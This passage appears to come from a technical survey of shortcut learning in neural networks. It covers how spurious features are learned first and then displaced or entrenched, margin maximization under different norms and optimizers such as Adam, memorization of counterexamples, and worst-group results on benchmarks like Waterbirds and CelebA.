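The networks learned the two features in separate sets of neurons. Neurons that learned the shortcut early mostly kept it, while others gradually developed large weights on the core entries. Qiu and colleagues offer an explanation for the parity case. Under simplifying assumptions, a neuron gets no gradient on the core entries if its shortcut weights are large enough relative to its core weights. Such neurons keep the shortcut, and a small network may not have enough other neurons to learn the core feature. The shortcut could therefore persist even without memorization.

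Whether the shortcut fades depends on p. When the correlation was high, the network's internal features retained information about the shortcut through long training, even with regularization. When the shortcut was right only about 60% of the time, the network partly unlearned it while learning the core feature, as both this information and the weights of the shortcut neurons declined.

As the core feature's logit grows, the best shortcut logit falls to half its early value, from 4.60 to 2.30 at p = 0.01 and from 0.41 to 0.20 at p = 0.4. This follows from the paper's loss formula, which is the same as that of the two-feature example. The paper mistakenly says that the best shortcut logit tends to zero and that shortcuts persist only because training stops too early. The corrected limit fits the experiments better, since it predicts a strong shortcut at high correlation and a weak one near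 60%, however long training lasts.

### A network that learns XOR

Qiu and colleagues assumed that the network learns the shortcut first and calculated what happens next. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that the shortcut comes first in their XOR model, where the label depends on whether two of the d inputs differ and a third input is the shortcut. Margalit Glasgow had already shown that, without a shortcut, such a network learns XOR from about d fresh examples times a power of log d.

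In a very short phase at the start of training, each neuron's weight on the shortcut input takes the same sign as its output weight. From then on, the neuron pushes the prediction toward the label that the shortcut indicates.

The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The core weights can grow at a similar rate, but the shortcut weights start out larger by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the shortcut determines nearly every prediction, and the network's margins on the majority and on the counterexamples are about equal in size and opposite in sign.

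The last phase takes up most of the training. As in the account of gradient starvation, the large margins on the majority examples slow the growth of the shortcut. They also nearly stop the growth of the core weights, whose gradient falls exponentially as the margins rise.

These phases lead to the theorem mentioned earlier, in which the network still gets nearly every counterexample wrong after as many examples as it would need to learn XOR alone. The theorem requires p to shrink faster than 1/log d because of the rule for the shortcut's growth. For a neuron with shortcut weight v, learning rate η and average majority margin m, each step changes v by about

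η v × (1 − p − 1/(1 + e^(−m)))

Growth stops when m reaches ln((1 − p)/p), where the counterexamples' pull balances the majority's. The network reaches this value if p is constant, but if p shrinks fast enough, the value grows too large for the network to reach during the run that the theorem covers.

LaBonte and Muthukumar expect the shortcut weight to overshoot this point and then fall, which would reduce the suppression and let the network learn XOR. In their simulations with 100 inputs and 10 neurons, the shortcut weights rose and then fell when p was large enough, and several neurons learned XOR around step 500. The average margin on counterexamples became positive. More neurons specialized in the core feature when p was larger.

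However, their simplified equations suggest a different order of events. The shortcut weight approaches its limit without overshooting, and a growing core feature then pushes it down. Learning XOR would then cause the shortcut's decline rather than depend on it. In the two-feature example, too, the shortcut's contribution falls from 2.20 to 1.10 only because the core feature grows.

### How long the crossing takes

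The simplified equations describe a single neuron whose shortcut weight has already settled. They give the time at which its core weight catches up. Let w₀ be the core weight at the start and G = ln((1 − p)/p) the margin at which the shortcut settles. The crossing time is

ln(√G / w₀) / (2p(1 − p)G)

The shortcut weight and the neuron's output weight both equal √G. The core weight grows exponentially at rate 2p(1 − p)G, where G is the square of the output weight and 2p(1 − p) is the same gradient factor that Qiu and colleagues found. The number of training steps is the crossing time divided by the learning rate.

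With a learning rate of 0.05 and w₀ = 0.001, which is about the typical starting value in the simulations, the results are:

| Minority share p | Core feature's relative speed, 4p(1 − p) | Steps until crossing | Counterexamples seen, at 5,000 examples per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 370 | 185,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 530 | 133,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 1,700 | 84,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 11,400 | 57,000 |

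Making counterexamples a hundred times rarer makes the delay about 31 times longer. The delay grows less than proportionally because a more reliable shortcut increases the neuron's output weight, which also speeds up learning of the core feature.

The theorem for vanishing p covers a run of about log(d)/η steps. This calculation suggests that the crossing takes roughly 1/(2p ln(1/p)) times as long, or about 70 times as long at p = 0.001. A network could therefore get every counterexample wrong at the end of that run and still learn the core feature later.

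The crossing times are rough. The single neuron carries both features, whereas the simulated networks put them in different neurons. The equations also use an upper bound on the core weight's growth in place of its actual growth, so the real crossing could take longer. The shortcut also takes time to settle, which adds about 250 steps at p = 0.1 if its weight starts near 0.01.

The formula is also wrong when the shortcut is weak. It gives 320 steps at p = 0.2 and 660 at p = 0.4, and the time grows without bound as p approaches 0.5, but a network without a useful shortcut learns XOR easily. The error arises because the calculation ties the neuron's output weight to its shortcut weight. The formula is more plausible for small p, where the shortcut is strong.

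Most importantly for real datasets, the calculation assumes fresh data and leaves out any noise that the network could use to memorize examples.

### Preferences that reverse during training

The XOR network moves from one feature to another. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) solved a simpler model in which such a change can be followed exactly. Their linear model trains on fresh data with a squared-error loss. The examples form two clusters on opposite sides of the origin. The shortcut is the cluster an example belongs to, and the example's position along another direction determines its label.

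The model learns the shortcut on a timescale of 1/(η(D + V)) and the core direction on a timescale of 1/(ηV), where D is the scaled squared distance of the cluster centers from the origin and V is the variance within each cluster. In the example, D is 16 and V is 0.1, so the core direction takes 161 times as long. The model first aligns with the shortcut, which alone classifies 90% of examples correctly, and later aligns almost perfectly with the core direction.

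Jain and colleagues describe the later stage as moving out of alignment with the shortcut. In their solution, though, if a model starts from zero, its weight along the shortcut direction rises to its final value and stays there. Alignment falls only because the rest of the weight vector grows.

The squared-error loss also helps to explain where the slowdown of 4p(1 − p) comes from. In the two-feature example with this loss and a large B, the shortcut's contribution s quickly settles at (1 − 2p)(1 − c), where c is the core feature's contribution. Substituting this into the equation for the core feature gives

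dc/dt = 4p(1 − p)(1 − c)

The factor is the same as for the logistic loss, even though the gradient of the squared error doesn't vanish at large margins. The slowdown therefore doesn't require the saturation behind gradient starvation. It arises because the shortcut already accounts for most of the label, which leaves less error for the core feature to correct. Under squared error, the model does eventually unlearn the shortcut, since s falls to zero as c approaches 1.

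Jain and colleagues also studied two groups of examples with slightly different labeling rules. The group on which the model did better could change twice during training. At first it was the group with more examples and more one-sided labels, then the group whose inputs varied more, and finally the group with the larger product of its share of the data and its standard deviation.

Two-layer networks showed similar reversals on rotated handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, changing a group's share of the data made almost no difference until late in training. Reversals also appeared on synthetic data in networks with up to five layers. But with a weight decay of 0.1, the final preference was for the group with more varied inputs, so the last reversal did not occur.

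On CelebA, the researchers trained only the final layer of a pretrained network. Some pairs of facial attributes showed a reversal, with gaps of a few percentage points, but several others didn't. These experiments measured which group a model classified better, not which feature it used. Still, they show that the gap at one point in training can be a poor guide to the gap later.

### Training on the same examples again

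In the XOR calculation at p = 0.001, the network sees about 57,000 different counterexamples before the crossing. The Waterbirds training set contains 240, so a network trained on it sees the same ones on every pass and can memorize them.

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) trained a linear model with and without noise inputs. In both cases, the data had a core feature, a shortcut with five times its scale, and a counterexample rate of p = 0.1. Without noise inputs, the model first relied on the shortcut, then shifted to the core feature and classified new counterexamples correctly. With noise inputs, it memorized the training counterexamples, brought the training loss to zero and kept relying on the shortcut. The rarity of counterexamples therefore can't explain the difference by itself.

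They then trained the model with noise inputs using a method that discourages memorization. An auxiliary model predicts the label of each training example without having trained on it. The method corrects these predicted probabilities and adds their logarithms to the main model's logits during training. Examples that the auxiliary model gets wrong become harder to fit, so they keep contributing to the gradient. With this method, the model learned the core feature despite the noise.

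According to an accompanying theorem, a model with noise inputs follows the shortcut on nearly every new example for any p below 0.499. As stated, the theorem requires only that the number of noise inputs be much larger than the logarithm of the number of training examples. This condition can't be enough, because a linear model with far fewer inputs than counterexamples can't memorize them all while following the shortcut on new data. The conclusion is more plausible when the noise inputs greatly outnumber the counterexamples, because the model can then memorize them using only small weights.

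The two-feature example gives an idea of when memorizing is also *faster*. Add d noise inputs, as Puli and colleagues did, and train on n examples, of which k are counterexamples. Consider the moment when the shortcut has settled and the core feature has barely begun to grow. The core feature raises a counterexample's margin at a speed of 2p(1 − p). The example's own noise vector has a squared length of about d, so memorizing raises the margin at an average speed of (1 − p)d/n. Dividing the second speed by the first, and using k = pn, gives

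d / (2k)

Memorizing is therefore faster when there are more than two noise inputs per counterexample. The main run by Puli and colleagues had about three. According to the earlier calculation with interference, the max-margin solution still relies on the core feature at that ratio, but slightly favors the shortcut when the ratio is eight.

If there are between two and somewhat fewer than eight noise inputs per counterexample, the model would tend to memorize first, even though the solution with the largest margin uses the core feature. In that range, the late phase could displace a shortcut after training accuracy has reached 100%. With many more noise inputs, memorizing is both faster and favored by the margin, so longer training wouldn't help. The exact limits apply only to this example, but deep networks could also learn one solution first while the margin favors another.

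After memorization, displacement would also take longer than the fresh-data formulas suggest. They assume that counterexamples keep producing large gradients until the network learns the core feature. Once the network has memorized the counterexamples, their gradients shrink along with the majority's.

Qiu and colleagues also trained on fixed datasets and got worse results than with fresh data. With 20,000 examples of the parity task, many runs ended with a low correlation with the core feature, and the result depended heavily on the random starting weights. With 40,000 examples, the final result was much worse when the shortcut was highly reliable. The staircase task showed a similar pattern with 60,000 examples. Memorization is a likely reason, since a stronger shortcut slows the learning of the core feature and gives the network more time to memorize the counterexamples. But it's unclear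 from these runs whether the networks would have recovered with much longer training.

Deep networks also show evidence of memorization on natural images. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that a small share of neurons affects accuracy strongly on minority training examples but only a little on majority ones.

### An experiment to separate delay from entrenchment

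Training a network for longer can show that a shortcut only delayed learning of the core feature, if accuracy on new counterexamples eventually rises. If accuracy doesn't rise, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may be stuck or may be learning the core feature too slowly for the run to show it. Repeating the training from a second starting point would help distinguish these two cases.

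The parity data of Qiu and colleagues would suit such an experiment, because networks can learn the core feature from fresh examples even when the shortcut is very reliable. One network would start from random weights and train on a fixed dataset until it memorized the counterexamples. The other would first learn the core feature from fresh data with the same p, then switch to the same fixed dataset. Both would keep training long after reaching 100% training accuracy, with regular tests on new counterexamples.

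If the first network eventually caught up with the second, the shortcut would only have caused a delay. If the second network went back to relying on the shortcut, the fixed dataset itself would favor the shortcut, as the theory of margin maximization and memorization predicts. If neither changed, the starting point would matter for at least as long as the experiment lasted, and the shortcut would be entrenched for practical purposes.

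Repeating the experiment with larger datasets at the same p would show what role memorization plays, because there would be more distinct counterexamples to memorize while their share stayed the same. If the first network then learned the core feature in fewer steps, its slower learning in the original experiment would be due to the small number of counterexamples rather than their small share.

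## Which margin is maximized, and whether training gets there

The max-margin solutions worked out so far are those that plain gradient descent approaches in a linear model. Training with other optimizers or architectures approaches different ones. A margin is large only relative to the size of the weights, and we can measure that size in more than one way.

### Three norms, three solutions

The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, the L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute value. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on a linear model maximizes the margin relative to the L2 norm. In the two-layer diagonal linear network from the discussion of grokking, the late phase favors the L1 norm.

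Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size. Weights with small gradients therefore move about as fast as weights with large ones. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proved that Adam takes a linear model to the largest margin relative to the L∞ norm, for a general class of learning-rate schedules.

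In the two-feature example with B = 10 and no counterexamples, the only condition is 10v + u ≥ 1, where v is the shortcut weight and u the core weight. The shortest vector in the L2 norm is proportional to (10, 1). In the L1 norm, a unit of weight gives ten times as much margin on the shortcut as on the core feature, so the shortest vector puts all its weight on the shortcut. In the L∞ norm, raising the smaller weight to match the larger one adds margin without increasing the norm, so the two weights are equal.

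| Norm | Shortcut weight v | Core weight u | Shortcut's share of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.100 | 0 | 100% |
| L2 | 0.099 | 0.0099 | 99% |
| L∞ | 0.091 | 0.091 | 91% |

All three solutions follow the shortcut whenever the features disagree. The late phase of gradient descent does not change this, because weights that start at zero keep a ratio of 10 to 1 from the first step to the limit. Under Adam, the weights stay equal throughout.

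In the diagonal network, the core feature's share of the logit does change. It starts at about 1% and, if every trainable parameter starts at 0.1, falls to 0.1% by the time the margin reaches 10. The late phase therefore strengthens the shortcut, though the shortcut was already deciding every prediction.

Adding a single counterexample makes all three norms give the same solution, u = 1 and v = 0, because the core feature's contribution c must then be at least 1 plus the size of the shortcut's contribution s. The argument for displacement in the two-feature example therefore doesn't depend on the optimizer.

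The norm matters more when information is spread over many inputs. Suppose the core feature appears in 20 inputs, each equal to the label, and the training data again contains no counterexamples. The L1 solution still gives all 20 zero weight. They supply 17% of the logit in the L2 solution and 67% in the L∞ solution. The L∞ solution would therefore follow the core feature on new counterexamples, although fitting the training data doesn't require this.

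Noise is spread over many inputs too, so the L∞ norm also makes memorizing cheap. Consider the data of Puli and colleagues, with 1,000 examples, 100 counterexamples and B = 10. The same large-sample approximation used earlier for the L2 norm also works for L∞:

| Norm | 300 noise inputs: s and c | 4,000 noise inputs: s and c |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| L2 | 0.09 and 0.99 | 0.75 and 0.11 |
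| L∞ | 4.5 and 0.5 | 0.11 and 0.01 |

The result in the L1 row has a short proof. If we average the margins within each group and then average the two group means, the shortcut cancels out. A unit of weight on the core input adds 1 to this average, while a unit on any noise input adds at most about 0.2. The average must be at least 1, so the solution with the smallest L1 norm puts all its weight on the core input.

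With 4,000 noise inputs, the L∞ solution memorizes nearly everything and does little better than chance on new examples of either group. With 300, it would classify about 84% of new majority examples and 21% of new counterexamples correctly. Puli and colleagues' 300-input run reached about 90% and 30%. The L2 solution can't explain those results, but they could come from an optimizer that favors the L∞ margin or from gradient descent that was still far from its limit.

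### When the best network is linear

For nonlinear networks, the max-margin solution is harder to find, and training may not reach it. In *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021) completely solved the case of two-layer leaky ReLU networks trained on linearly separable, symmetric data. Leaky ReLU units pass positive inputs unchanged and shrink negative ones. Symmetric means that for every training input x, the set also contains −x with the opposite label.

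On symmetric data, the network with the largest margin is a linear classifier, the same one that a linear model would reach. The proof adds a copy of each neuron whose weights all have the opposite sign. Adding these copies doesn't reduce the normalized margin when the data is symmetric, and each neuron and its copy together compute a linear function.

Lyu, Wang and colleagues also proved that if the starting weights are small enough, gradient descent in infinitesimal steps converges to this classifier with probability at least 1 − 2^(−(m − 1)), where m is the number of neurons. For ten neurons, this lower bound is about 99.8%.

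The two-feature data are symmetric if both labels are equally common in each group, so the theorem covers them. Early in training, every neuron turns toward the average of label times input, or away from it. At p = 0.1 that average is (8, 1), only 7 degrees from the shortcut's axis. The network still ends up using only the core feature. This is probably the cleanest proof that a nonlinear network can start out relying almost entirely on a shortcut and later stop using it. But the proof doesn't establish how long that takes, and it doesn't rule out memorization. If the data include noise inputs and stay symmetric, the network converges to the linear max-margin solution for those data, which may favor the shortcut.

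The result is also fragile. Lyu, Wang and colleagues could add three examples to any linearly separable dataset and make the network converge to a classifier with a straight boundary, even though a bent boundary would give a larger margin. All three examples have the same label. One lies far out along the linear max-margin direction, and the other two lie close to the boundary, far out in opposite directions along it. Training longer doesn't help, because the straight boundary is the limit of training.

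### How early choices survive

The neurons' early turn toward a few directions is called early alignment. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) describes it precisely for two-layer ReLU and leaky ReLU networks with small starting weights. While the weights are tiny, the network's output is close to zero on every example. Each neuron's direction changes much faster than its size, and the neuron settles on one of a few directions determined by the data. This takes time proportional to ln(1/λ), where λ is the scale of the starting weights. Studies that follow the whole course of training usually find one or two such directions, and four for XOR.

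While all outputs are near zero, every example has equal weight in the gradient, so counterexamples have no more influence than their share p of the data. They produce large gradients once the shortcut has fitted the majority, but by then the neurons' directions are already set.

*Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (Min et al., 2023) includes a small experiment with 50 neurons. The neurons aligned before they grew and before the loss fell. When the loss was close to zero, the first layer still used only a few directions.

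Boursier and Flammarion proved that alignment can permanently prevent a network from fitting its training data. They constructed a simple dataset on which this happens even with infinitely many neurons and unlimited training time, because by the end of the alignment phase no neurons are left pointing in some of the directions that a good solution needs.

The symmetric case shows that alignment with a shortcut isn't always permanent, but there the surviving neurons only had to rotate together toward the core feature. A core feature that needs neurons pointing in several directions may be harder to recover, because the late phase starts with neurons that all point in one or two. No theorem settles this for realistic networks. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), a survey chapter, describes extending these results to more than two layers as "widely open".

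### Distance in input space and in hidden space

For a linear model, gradient descent maximizes the L2 margin in input space, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training examples. In a deep network, the last layer separates the classes in the space of hidden features, and training can widen the margin there by scaling up whichever feature is easiest to scale. The boundary can still pass close to the examples in input space, as it did in the two-moons experiment of Pezeshki and colleagues.

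A dataset of three examples shows the difference. Two have label +1, at (1, 1) and (1, −1), and one has label −1, at (−1, 0). The first coordinate is a simple linear feature. The second is a nonlinear feature, equal to ±1 for the +1 class and 0 for the −1 class. A straight boundary that uses only the first coordinate is 1 unit from every example. A bent boundary halfway between the classes is 1.12 units from every example, so the largest margin in input space requires both features.

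A two-layer ReLU network without bias terms has the largest margin, relative to the size of its weights, when it ignores the second input. Turning a neuron's weights toward (1, 1) without changing their size increases the margin on that example but reduces the margin on (1, −1) by more. Margin maximization late in training therefore does not favor adding the second feature, consistent with the theorem of Morwani and colleagues.

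*Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues, 2020) describes how training in the kernel regime maximizes a different margin, measured in the space of the network's fixed initial features. This margin can grow for a long time even though that space has little to do with the final solution.

### Adam against gradient descent on data with shortcuts

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares the features that networks learn under Adam and gradient descent. In its theoretical model, one class forms a single cluster and the other forms two, one above and one below. The first coordinate alone separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends and uses both coordinates.

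Gradient descent provably turns every neuron toward the first coordinate, which gives a straight boundary. The analysis replaces Adam with a simplified version, sign descent, which uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. A small gradient toward the second coordinate therefore moves a neuron as far as a large gradient toward the first, so some neurons end up at 45 degrees and the boundary bends.

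The proof uses a loss that is linear in the margin, so its gradient never shrinks. The model therefore has no starvation and no late phase of the usual kind. The two optimizers differ because they weight the coordinates differently from the start.

The experiments used ordinary Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small random batches. One task was to tell images of the digit 0 from images of 1 and 2. A small colored patch was a perfect shortcut in training, and the colors were swapped in testing. A second task placed digits above photographs of cars and trucks, and the digit matched the label on 95% of training examples. A third used the staircase functions of Qiu and colleagues.

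| Accuracy | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Colored patch, colors swapped | 66.6% | 86% |
| Digit above vehicle, worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Same, last layer retrained on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Staircase functions, test data | 89.6% | 97.9% |

Networks trained with Adam did better each time, but on the digits and vehicles they still misclassified about 86% of the worst group. Retraining only the last layer on data with the groups equally represented recovered most of the lost accuracy. So the networks had learned a good deal about the vehicles but mostly weren't using it.

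On the staircase data, the researchers also measured how well a retrained last layer could recover each feature. For the core feature, the correlation was 0.87 under Adam and 0.51 under SGD. For the shortcut, it was 0.36 under Adam and 0.78 under SGD. Adam's networks had thus learned more of the core feature and kept less of the shortcut, at a similar training loss.

Adam also had higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge how one sentence relates to another, and negation words are the shortcut. The researchers chose the settings for both optimizers by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so the comparison shows what each can achieve when the groups are known.

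The results of Vasudeva and colleagues don't establish that L∞ margin maximization caused the difference. They didn't measure whether the difference grew or shrank late in training, and their own theory accounts for it without any margin maximization. The L∞ margin is still a possible explanation, because the colored patch covers 4 of an image's 196 pixels and the digit covers many more, much like the example with 20 core inputs. But on the data of Puli and colleagues, the L∞ solution is the worst of the three, so a ranking from one dataset may not hold in general.

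### Adam's margin depends on the learning rate

Whether Adam really maximizes the L∞ margin in deep networks is doubtful. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, studied learning rates that change in proportion to t^α, where α = 0 is a constant rate and negative values mean decay. For a network of depth L without bias terms, they found three regimes:

| Schedule | Margin that Adam maximizes |
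|---|---|
| α below 1/L − 1 | L∞ |
| α from 1/L − 1 to 1/L − ½ | L∞, if the gradient settles into a direction with no zero entries |
| α above 1/L − ½ | no fixed margin |

For a linear model (L = 1), a constant rate is at the lower edge of the middle regime. With more than two layers, it falls in the last regime. For linear networks this deep, Gronich and Vardi proved that no squared norm describes Adam's implicit bias. When each layer had one unit, they could vary the final direction continuously on the same two training examples by changing only the starting weights.

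The cause is Adam's running average of squared gradients. Old gradients fade from it at a fixed rate, but in the last regime new gradients shrink about as fast. The large gradients from early training therefore keep a permanent share of the average, and the ratios between the weights' step sizes stop changing. From then on, Adam behaves like gradient descent with a separate, exponentially growing step size for each weight. It therefore maximizes a weighted L2 margin, whose norm penalizes a weight more if it had large gradients early in training.

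This is a second way early training can shape the late phase, and it might work against shortcuts, because shortcut weights tend to have the largest early gradients. Suppose that in the two-feature example without counterexamples, the frozen penalty on the shortcut weight v is ten times that on the core weight u. Minimizing 10v² + u² subject to 10v + u ≥ 1 gives equal weights, so the shortcut supplies 91% of the logit, as it does under the L∞ norm. Nobody has tested whether deep networks benefit in this way.

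Gronich and Vardi tested their theory on three-layer ReLU networks that classified 1,024 handwritten digits as even or odd. The fastest-decaying schedule reached the largest L∞ margin, and flatter schedules reached smaller ones. In practice, Adam adds a constant to its denominator, usually 10⁻⁸. Once the gradients are smaller than that constant, Adam acts like plain gradient descent and should drift toward the L2 margin. But the differences in L∞ margin between the schedules lasted to the end of runs of up to a million steps.

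Batch size also affects which margin is maximized. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) constructed datasets on which Adam converges to the L2 solution if it processes one example at a time. They found that, in general, the margin Adam maximizes when run this way depends on the data. Signum, a closely related optimizer that uses only the sign of the averaged gradient, keeps its L∞ bias at any batch size.

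### How near a real run comes to the limit

The formula of Soudry and colleagues, w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t), gives a rough idea of how long displacement takes once a network has fitted its counterexamples by memorizing. Suppose that the max-margin solution uses only the core feature, and treat the remainder ρ as constant. The core feature then gains 1 on the shortcut each time ln t rises by 1. If the shortcut leads by some amount, training has to run longer by a factor of e raised to that amount:

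| Shortcut's lead over the core feature | Factor by which training must lengthen |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 20 |
| 5 | 150 |
| 10 | 22,000 |

Doubling a run's length gains only 0.7. In Puli and colleagues' 300-input data, the L2 solution gives s = 0.09 and c = 0.99, and the gain between pass 10,000 and pass 50,000 would be about 1.4. A run of that length could easily end with the shortcut still ahead, even though it is approaching a solution that relies on the core feature.

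When the model can't memorize, the slow convergence hardly matters. In the two-feature example with p = 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, the core feature overtakes the shortcut after 200 steps. After 20,000 steps (t = 1,000), the weights are within about 1 degree of the max-margin direction.

Gradient descent also made fast progress in Bao's simulations. On datasets with two inputs and 50 examples, it reached a cosine of 0.999 with the max-margin direction in 115 to 195 steps, taking longer when the margin was smaller. The theorem guarantees only a cosine of about γ (the best achievable margin) or √γ. In the two-feature example, where γ is about 0.10, the first gradient step already has a cosine of 0.12, even though it points almost exactly along the shortcut. At a cosine of √γ, or 0.32, the shortcut's contribution would still be about 30 times as large as the core feature's.

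The scale of the starting weights can make the limit unreachable in practice. For a diagonal network trained on three examples from a starting scale of 1, Moroshko and colleagues found that getting close to the L1 solution required a training loss of about 10⁻⁴³⁴.

Adam reduces the loss much faster than gradient descent. Under gradient descent on a linear model, the loss falls like 1/t. Gronich and Vardi proved that for Adam with a constant learning rate and more than two layers, the loss falls exponentially, at a rate set mainly by the decay rate of the running average of squared gradients. With the common decay setting of 0.999, the loss shrinks by a factor of e about every 2,000 steps, so the smallest margin grows by 1 in that time. Gradient descent would have to multiply its total training time by about 2.7 for each such increase. But in this regime Adam approaches a solution that depends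 on its own early gradients, so the extra speed helps against a shortcut only if that solution favors the core feature.

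## What image and text benchmarks show about longer training

Worst-group accuracy should rise late in training if the network is slowly approaching a solution that uses the core feature, and stay flat or fall if that solution uses the shortcut. Most of the evidence comes from Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, four datasets with known shortcuts.

### Early stopping hurts ordinary training

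Sagawa and colleagues found that networks trained until they fit everything do badly on the worst group, and that early stopping or strong weight decay can rescue them. The rescue works for only one of the two training methods they compared. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) needs group labels and keeps shifting weight toward whichever group has the highest loss. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss. With the same settings and only the training length changed, worst-group accuracy was:

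| | Ordinary, stopped early | Ordinary, full length | Group DRO, stopped early | Group DRO, full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 6.7% | 60.0% | 86.0% | 76.9% |
| CelebA | 25.0% | 41.1% | 88.3% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 65.7% | 77.7% | 66.4% |

Under ordinary training, stopping early greatly reduced worst-group accuracy on both image datasets and made no difference on MultiNLI. The early-stopped Waterbirds network classified only 7.1% of the worst group correctly, even on the training set. When a network can't fit every example, ordinary training leaves the counterexamples misclassified because they are few. Strong weight decay had a similar effect, with worst-group accuracies of 21.3% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on CelebA under ordinary training, compared with 84.6% and 86.7% under group DRO.

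On Waterbirds, longer ordinary training led the network to classify most new counterexamples correctly, but two measurements aren't enough to tell when that happened. As in the two-feature example, the core feature may have overtaken the shortcut while the network was still making training errors, before the late phase began. The network also ended with 100% accuracy on the worst group's training images and 60% on new ones, so it must have fitted many of the training images in a way that didn't generalize.

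### What tuning changed

Ordinary training can do far better than these baselines. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried 50 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay and batch size for each method and dataset. They chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Ordinary training then reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA.

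The best-performing CelebA network used a weight decay of 0.1, nominally the same strength at which Sagawa and colleagues got 37.8%. Other settings must explain the difference, so any single curve is weak evidence.

Idrissi and colleagues also compared two ways of balancing the groups. One samples each group equally often, which on average is the same as giving the rare examples more weight. The other discards data until every group is as small as the smallest. The stopping points they selected, in passes through the data, were very different:

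| Longest run allowed | Ordinary | Groups weighted equally | Groups cut to equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 360 | 257 | 3 | 175 |
| CelebA, 60 | 40 | 6 | 8 |
| MultiNLI, 7 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| CivilComments, 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

On images, ordinary training did best late in the run. This isn't evidence of a late switch away from shortcut features, because the stopping points of the five best settings on Waterbirds varied by more than 100 passes through the data, which suggests that performance changed fairly little over that range. The weighted runs peaked early and then declined, while runs on the reduced data stayed stable.

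When the researchers allowed only weak weight decay and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four datasets, fell by 9.4 points for ordinary training, 12 for weighted groups, 10.3 for group DRO and 1.5 for training on the reduced data. This comparison changes both weight decay and early stopping, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training length.

### Curves that go well past a perfect fit

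In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained networks without early stopping, using about three times the standard number of steps on CelebA. Training loss reached about 10⁻⁴ on Waterbirds and 10⁻³ on CelebA and CivilComments. A logistic loss of 10⁻³ corresponds to a margin of about 7, so these networks were well into the late phase.

The paper is mainly about balancing classes, which requires no group labels. In CelebA, for example, this means giving more weight to blond hair, the rarer label. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy under this weighting collapsed during training and ended no higher than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting on the minority group within the rarer class, such as blond men, because the network is trained on the same few images repeatedly. Removing examples from the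 larger class until the classes were equal in size worked much better on CelebA, but it worked badly on Waterbirds, where it also discards most of the 184 landbirds on water.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* that weighting whole groups equally leads to the same collapse on CelebA and CivilComments. One version of this weighting also led to collapse on MultiNLI.

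None of these papers reports a late jump in worst-group accuracy like the jumps in grokking. That is only weak evidence against slow displacement. By the linear estimate given earlier, making a run three times as long reduces the shortcut's lead over the core feature by about 1.1, so a shortcut that leads by 5 would look entrenched throughout the run.

### Why extra weight on the minority fades

Weighting examples does not change the max-margin solution of a linear model, so any effect of the weights must fade as training approaches that solution.

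A short calculation shows how the effect wears off. When margins are large, an example with weight ω and margin m contributes a gradient of about

ω e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln ω))

so weighting an example is like subtracting ln ω from its margin. Suppose that two equally large classes have similar margins and that one has 256 times the weight of the other. Their pulls balance when the logit shifts toward the heavier class by half of ln 256, or about 2.8. That is a huge shift when typical margins are around 1. When they are around 10, it moves the boundary by about a quarter of the distance to the examples on either side. The shift stays the same size while everything around it grows.

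In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that the effect of importance weights on real networks faded with longer training. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 for 1,000 passes, with weight ratios from 1:256 to 256:1. Early on, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs, but by the end there was no clear relation. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, close to the 78% agreement among networks that differed only in random seed. A language model fine-tuned to detect paraphrases behaved similarly. Weight decay preserved some of the effect, while dropout did not. The weight decay result fits the margin-maximization theory because weight decay stops the margins from growing.

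Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a formal analysis based on the implicit bias of gradient descent. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) replicates the main finding. These experiments weight classes rather than shortcut groups, but the argument about margins is the same.

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied why weighting helps at first. They trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Without loss weighting, the network separated the two large classes by step 40, the large from the small by step 150, and the two small classes from each other only at step 183. With loss weighting, it had learned all these distinctions to a similar degree by step 70.

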